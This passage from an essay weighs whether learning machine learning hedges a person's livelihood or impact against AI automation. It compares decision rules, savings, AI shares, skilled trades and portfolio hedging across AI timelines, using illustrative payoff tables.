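| Work and save | 55 | 50 | 45 | 50 | 45 | 50 |

If the three futures are equally likely, studying ML has the highest expected value. People usually defend expected value for choices they face many times, because the luck evens out, but a person will live through the arrival of transformative AI at most once. The ranking also depends on the probabilities. If the plateau and gradual automation stay equally likely, saving overtakes studying ML once the chance of fast automation passes 39%.

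Expected value also treats a rise from 10 to 20 as no better than a rise from 90 to 100. Most people would disagree if the numbers were their income. If every doubling is worth the same instead, the ML plan is as good as a guaranteed 36.8, the cube root of 50 × 100 × 10. Training for work with people or hands is as good as a guaranteed 47.6, and saving is as good as 49.8. ML drops from first place to last even though the forecasts are the same. This is probably the most sensible of the rules for someone protecting a livelihood, though how cautious they should be depends on their savings and dependents.

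Maximin means choosing the plan with the best worst case, which here is saving. The philosopher John Rawls defended it for cases where people can't judge the probabilities, couldn't accept the worst outcomes, and care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. A parent with no savings and a large mortgage might fit that description, but a 22-year-old who could move back in with their parents probably doesn't. Saving would still be the maximin choice even if ML's payoff under gradual automation were 10,000, which seems too cautious for nearly anyone.

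Minimax regret means choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is ML. Its defenders like that it needs no probabilities and still counts missed opportunities. But adding a new plan can reverse its ranking of the existing ones. Suppose the person hears about a fourth plan, putting everything into AI shares, which pays 30, 70 and 90. The best result under fast automation is now 90, so ML's largest regret rises from 35 to 80, while saving's stays at 50. ML now ranks below saving, although neither plan has changed. Ord's objection to choosing by regret, that it ignores how likely each regret is, also applies here.

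The table also leaves out the bust. If a bust is as likely as each of the other futures, and in it the ML student gets 25, the person trained for work with people or hands gets 55 and the saver gets 50, their averages become 46.3, 51.3 and 50. When a table like this ranks ML first, it is worth checking which futures it leaves out.

Most people can also mix plans. If half the effort brought half the benefit, someone who kept their job and studied in the evenings would get 52.5, 75 and 27.5, for an average of 51.7. Their largest regret would be 25, lower than for any of the three pure plans. Half an education may bring much less than half the pay of a full one, though, because employers don't hire half-trained people. Mixing works better for someone who can use a little ML in their current job.

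### The same skill for different people

In this example with illustrative figures, AI is equally likely to boom or go bust, and learning ML adds 30 in a boom and 5 in a bust. The first person is a software engineer who owns technology shares. The second is a lawyer who drafts contracts, a task that AI takes over in the boom. The third is a teacher whose pay is the same either way.

| Person | Boom, without ML | Bust, without ML | Boom, with ML | Bust, with ML |
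|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer with technology shares | 140 | 70 | 170 | 75 |
| Lawyer | 50 | 90 | 80 | 95 |
| Teacher | 70 | 70 | 100 | 75 |

The skill widens the gap between the engineer's boom and bust incomes from 70 to 95 and narrows the lawyer's from 40 to 15. It adds an average of 17.5 for each of them. But if every doubling of income is worth the same, the skill is as good as a guaranteed 20.1 to the lawyer, 16.6 to the teacher and 13.9 to the engineer. The lawyer values it above its average payoff because it insures them, paying more when their other income is low. The engineer values it below that average because it pays more when their other income is already high.

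People who work in technology can overlook how much their finances already depend on the industry. Besides their salary, they may have shares in their employer, an index fund full of other technology companies and a house in a city where demand from technology workers sets prices. According to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026), seven big technology companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value in about six weeks this autumn. An engineer studying ML at the time would have seen their savings and their chances of finding a new job fall together.

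Teachers and lawyers are less insulated than the table suggests. Baker (2026), in *The AI Bubble*, points out that index funds, pension funds and some insurers invested heavily in AI companies, so a crash also hurts people who never chose to bet on AI. If it led to a recession, nearly everyone would suffer. A teacher with a large pension might therefore be closer to the engineer's position than they think. The lawyer's hedge also depends on finding ML work during the boom, when they would be a beginner competing with experienced engineers and AI. If the skill added only 10 in the boom instead of 30, the hedge would probably be too small to justify hundreds of hours of study.

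A computer science student, in a comment on *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, plans to hedge against job automation by buying shares in companies working on AGI. The shares insure the student against a future in which AI takes programming jobs and makes its owners rich. But they make a bust worse for the student, because programming jobs and AI shares would probably fall together. The student would also need some cash or other investments to be covered in both cases.

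### Other uses for the hours and the money

A person who can earn $40 an hour after tax gives up $20,000 by studying for 500 hours. If they live on $40,000 a year, that money would cover six months of expenses, and they could use it in any emergency. To be the best hedge, learning ML therefore has to protect them better than both other skills and the savings would. The costs below are rough, and the last two columns are judgements about livelihood only.

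| Option | Cost | Does well in | Does badly in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML | 200–500 hours for a programmer, more for others | Gradual automation | A bust; full automation |
| AI policy | A few months to a year | Gradual automation, if governments and donors pay for it | A plateau in which interest fades |
| Operations (running an organisation) | Little for someone from business | A plateau; gradual automation | Full automation |
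| General software | Little for a programmer, a year or more for others | A plateau | Automation of coding |
| A skilled trade | About four years, usually with apprentice pay | A plateau; the first years after AI can do office work | Cheap, capable robots |
| Savings | $20,000 in place of 500 hours' study | Short periods without work; a bust | Confiscation; high inflation |
| AI shares | The same $20,000 | Fast automation, if owners keep their property | A bust |

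Todd thinks that a skill gains value from AI if it is hard to automate fully, if it makes AI more useful, if society could use far more of what it produces, and if other people find it hard to learn. ML does well on the last three and badly on the first. The skilled trades are nearly the reverse. AI can't easily fix a leaking pipe, and plumbing takes years to learn, but households need only so many repairs. Electricians who work on data centres in Virginia have already had large pay rises, which Todd attributes to a shortage of people with their training. These electricians are also more exposed to a bust than those who wire houses.

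Todd still doesn't think it makes much sense for a student who could go into consulting to become a plumber. He suggests starting from what each job pays now and then asking how AI will change it. The gap is large, so plumbers may take a long time to catch up even if their pay rises and consultants' pay falls. Suppose a consultant earns 100 and a plumber 60, and the consultant's pay falls by 5% a year while the plumber's rises by 5%. The plumber earns more after about five years but needs about ten to catch up in total earnings, even before counting the cost of training. Todd would rather the student looked for office work that is hard for AI, such as managing people or sorting out messy problems. He sees a stronger case for a trade if someone was already torn between that and college.

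This argument works best if change is slow. In the same interview, Todd described how AI might do 0.5% of a job in one year, 4% the next, 32% the year after, and then nearly all of it. On that path, the consultant's pay could collapse well before the five years are up. Plumbers would not be safe for long either. Todd very roughly estimates that the world's car factories, if converted, could make about a billion robots a year. Displaced office workers could also crowd into the trades and lower pay. Todd mentions that when ride-hailing apps made it easier to become a driver in London, pay fell by about 20% and the number of drivers tripled. Long apprenticeships slow this kind of competition, which helps people who have already finished one.

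The software engineer on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that ML might narrow their options compared with broader skills, making it hard to hedge. The narrowness seems a fairly small problem, since someone who learns ML can still write ordinary software. But ML and ordinary programming lose value in the same futures. AI that can do ML engineering can do most other programming, and a technology crash hurts both. Operations or policy would give a programmer more insurance. Todd says that people can move into policy and government roles within a couple of months without an AI background. He also says that in surveys, organisations that 80,000 Hours considers impactful often name management, accounting and hiring among their main shortages.

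Of Dollars and Data's *How to Invest for a Post-AGI World* recommends learning to care for people, because families may always prefer a human to do it, and acquiring more technical skills, because somebody will have to deploy and manage the AI. Care work pays if automation goes very far, and technical skills pay if it stops short. Few people have time to become good at both, so many would do better to combine one skill with savings.

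### Labour, capital and savings

After full automation, people without wages would live on what they own or what others give them. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that ownership would then matter more than it does today. Rich people currently have trouble hiring talent because they often can't tell who is good, there are few good people to hire, and the best of them care about things besides pay. But a company can make as many copies of an AI that does research as it can afford the chips to run. Money would then buy results more easily, while most people would lose the main thing they have to sell, their labor. *The Intelligence Curse*, a later series of essays, repeats the argument.

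A commenter objected that Google fell behind OpenAI and Anthropic despite having more money, data and chips. But that happened while talent was still scarce, so it is weak evidence about a world where anyone with money can buy as much talent as they like. If the essay is right, someone who expects fast full automation should value a year's savings above a year's study, and prioritize owning assets over gaining knowledge.

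Savings are less certain to carry over. Some readers of the essay thought that saving money to spend after AGI was a bad strategy, even if money still existed. The new economy might run on commands instead of prices, and a war or a coup could wipe out what people had owned. Even if savings survived, extra wealth might add little to a life of abundance, since owning a whole planet would hardly make someone happier than owning half of one. One reader doubted that AIs would give up resources for cash, but thought a share in a nuclear power plant might keep its value, as long as the owners could hold on to the plant. *Keeping capital is the challenge* adds that capital will keep its value only if investors can still get reliable information.

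The claim that saving is the safest plan assumes that savings keep their value. In the livelihood table, the saver gets 45 under fast automation. If there is an even chance that savings become worthless, the saver's average falls to 22.5 and the worst case to 0. Maximin would then favour training for manual work or work with people.

*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* tells readers to take the family trip to Italy now instead of saving the money. If AI goes well, money will add less to their lives in 2040 than it does today, and if it goes badly, they may be dead. The advice is sound for those two futures, but it doesn't help someone who loses their job in 2029 and waits years for governments to share out the gains, which is when savings would help most.

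In the long run, Todd expects a world that survives AI to be 100 or 1,000 times richer, so that an ordinary person would be much better off even if billionaires gained far more. He therefore doubts it is worth looking for a job that AI still won't be doing in 40 years. But he also told Super Data Science Podcast that governments might become like those of oil states, which depend on a valuable asset and have little need of their workers. People who can't threaten to strike would find it harder to demand a share of the wealth. In his 2024 advice, he suggested getting citizenship of a country likely to control AI wealth, such as the United States. Learning ML might help a little with that, since rich countries often make it easier for skilled engineers to immigrate.

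AI shares are a more direct hedge against losing one's wages to AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models an economy in which a sudden advance raises total consumption by half but also halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes a quarter less. With the paper's figures, dividends from AI companies rise to 3.2 times their old level, and dividends from other companies to 1.2 times. AI shares therefore pay the household most when it is poorest. They insure it only partly, because founders and early investors hold much of the wealth privately, and the possibility of extinction further reduces the insurance's value.

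The paper is unusual evidence because Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents generate everything after the preface. But its logic is easy to check, and it suggests that AI shares may be expensive insurance. If the chance of such an advance is 1% in each period, investors in the model pay about twice as much per dollar of dividends for AI shares as for others. Nobody can be sure how much of today's prices reflects demand for insurance and how much is a bubble.

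In the model, AI shares and ML skills both do well under gradual automation and badly in a bust. They differ under fast full automation, where the shares may soar but the skill becomes nearly worthless because it is still labour. For someone who fears that future in particular, shares are a better hedge than studying ML. They are a poor place for money that person may need next year, because prices can drop quickly, as when Nvidia's shares fell 23% in a single week in November.

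### When the aim is to do good

A person who cares only about total good has little reason to reduce their own risk. A second million dollars improves someone's life less than the first did, but saving a second life does as much good as saving the first. One person's work is also usually too small to change how much good the next piece of work does. If ML gives them a 10% chance of doing 1,000 units of good, and a safer path would certainly do 50, they should choose ML because its expected good is 100 units.

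They still have to pay rent. Todd recommends having a "plan Z" for when everything goes wrong, such as returning to an old job or moving in with a friend. Having a fallback makes it easier to take risks, and a person who can't think of one may need to build up savings first. Personal insurance therefore serves the second aim by letting someone keep taking risks for it.

Hedging usually protects a livelihood by reducing risk, but a person who hedges to do more good can end up taking on more risk. Suppose a donor considers two futures equally likely, one where AI advances fast and one where it stalls, and thinks a dollar will do three times as much good in the fast one. With 100 dollars in either future, they expect to do 0.5 × 100 × 3 + 0.5 × 100 = 200 units of good. An investment that pays 150 dollars in the fast future and 50 in the slow one raises this to 250, although the average payout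 is still 100 dollars and the donor bears more risk. People call this mission hedging. ML skill could work similarly because it is most useful when safety work is most urgent, but only while people can still do some of that work.

A community has a better reason than an individual to prepare for more than one future, because the hundredth person preparing for the same future usually adds less than the first. Suppose 100 people can each prepare for short or long timelines, short timelines have a 30% chance, and quadrupling the number of people preparing for a future doubles what they achieve in it. If everyone prepares for long timelines, the community's expected achievement is 0.7 × √100 = 7. If 16 people prepare for short timelines and 84 for long ones, it rises to 0.3 × √16 + 0.7 × √84 = 7.6, even though each person still specialises completely.

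In his essay for Forethought, Ord recommends hedging in roughly this sense. He wants the portfolio of work to favour short timelines somewhat more than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared if AI came soon. If success under short timelines counts double in the example, the best number of people preparing for them rises from 16 to 42 of the 100. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should do much more of this hedging. He suspects that people already working on AI safety may have gone too far and be betting on an early arrival. If 70 of the 100 people in the example were already preparing for short timelines, the next person would do about 1.8 times as much good by preparing for long ones, even with the double weight.

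Long timelines also call for different preparation. Ord notes that by 2035 there could be new leading AI companies, perhaps because a bubble burst and ruined the old ones, and China might be ahead in chips. The type of network behind today's chatbots didn't exist nine years before he wrote. He advises people preparing for that world to rely less on the details of this one, and a student learning ML for the long run would do well to follow that advice. He also advises them to avoid claims that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happened for years, and a community that staked its reputation on 2027 may regret not doing so.

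The portfolio argument is a limited guide for one person. Nobody has a reliable count of how many people are preparing for each timeline, and Ord says he isn't sure whether the community is overbetting. If hundreds of readers took his advice at once, they could create the opposite imbalance. Dividing people into two groups also exaggerates the choice, because some work helps under both timelines. A basic ML course probably does, while a doctorate helps mainly if timelines are long.

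People aren't interchangeable the way dollars are, either. According to Super Data Science's summary of its interview with Todd, about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and perhaps only 20 on preventing AI from giving a few people extreme power, a problem that needs many non-technical workers. If the two problems were equally important and the square-root rule held for both, one more person would add about seven times as much to the second as to the first. A student should consider that seriously before enrolling in an ML course, but someone who would be ten times better at technical research than at politics should still learn ML.
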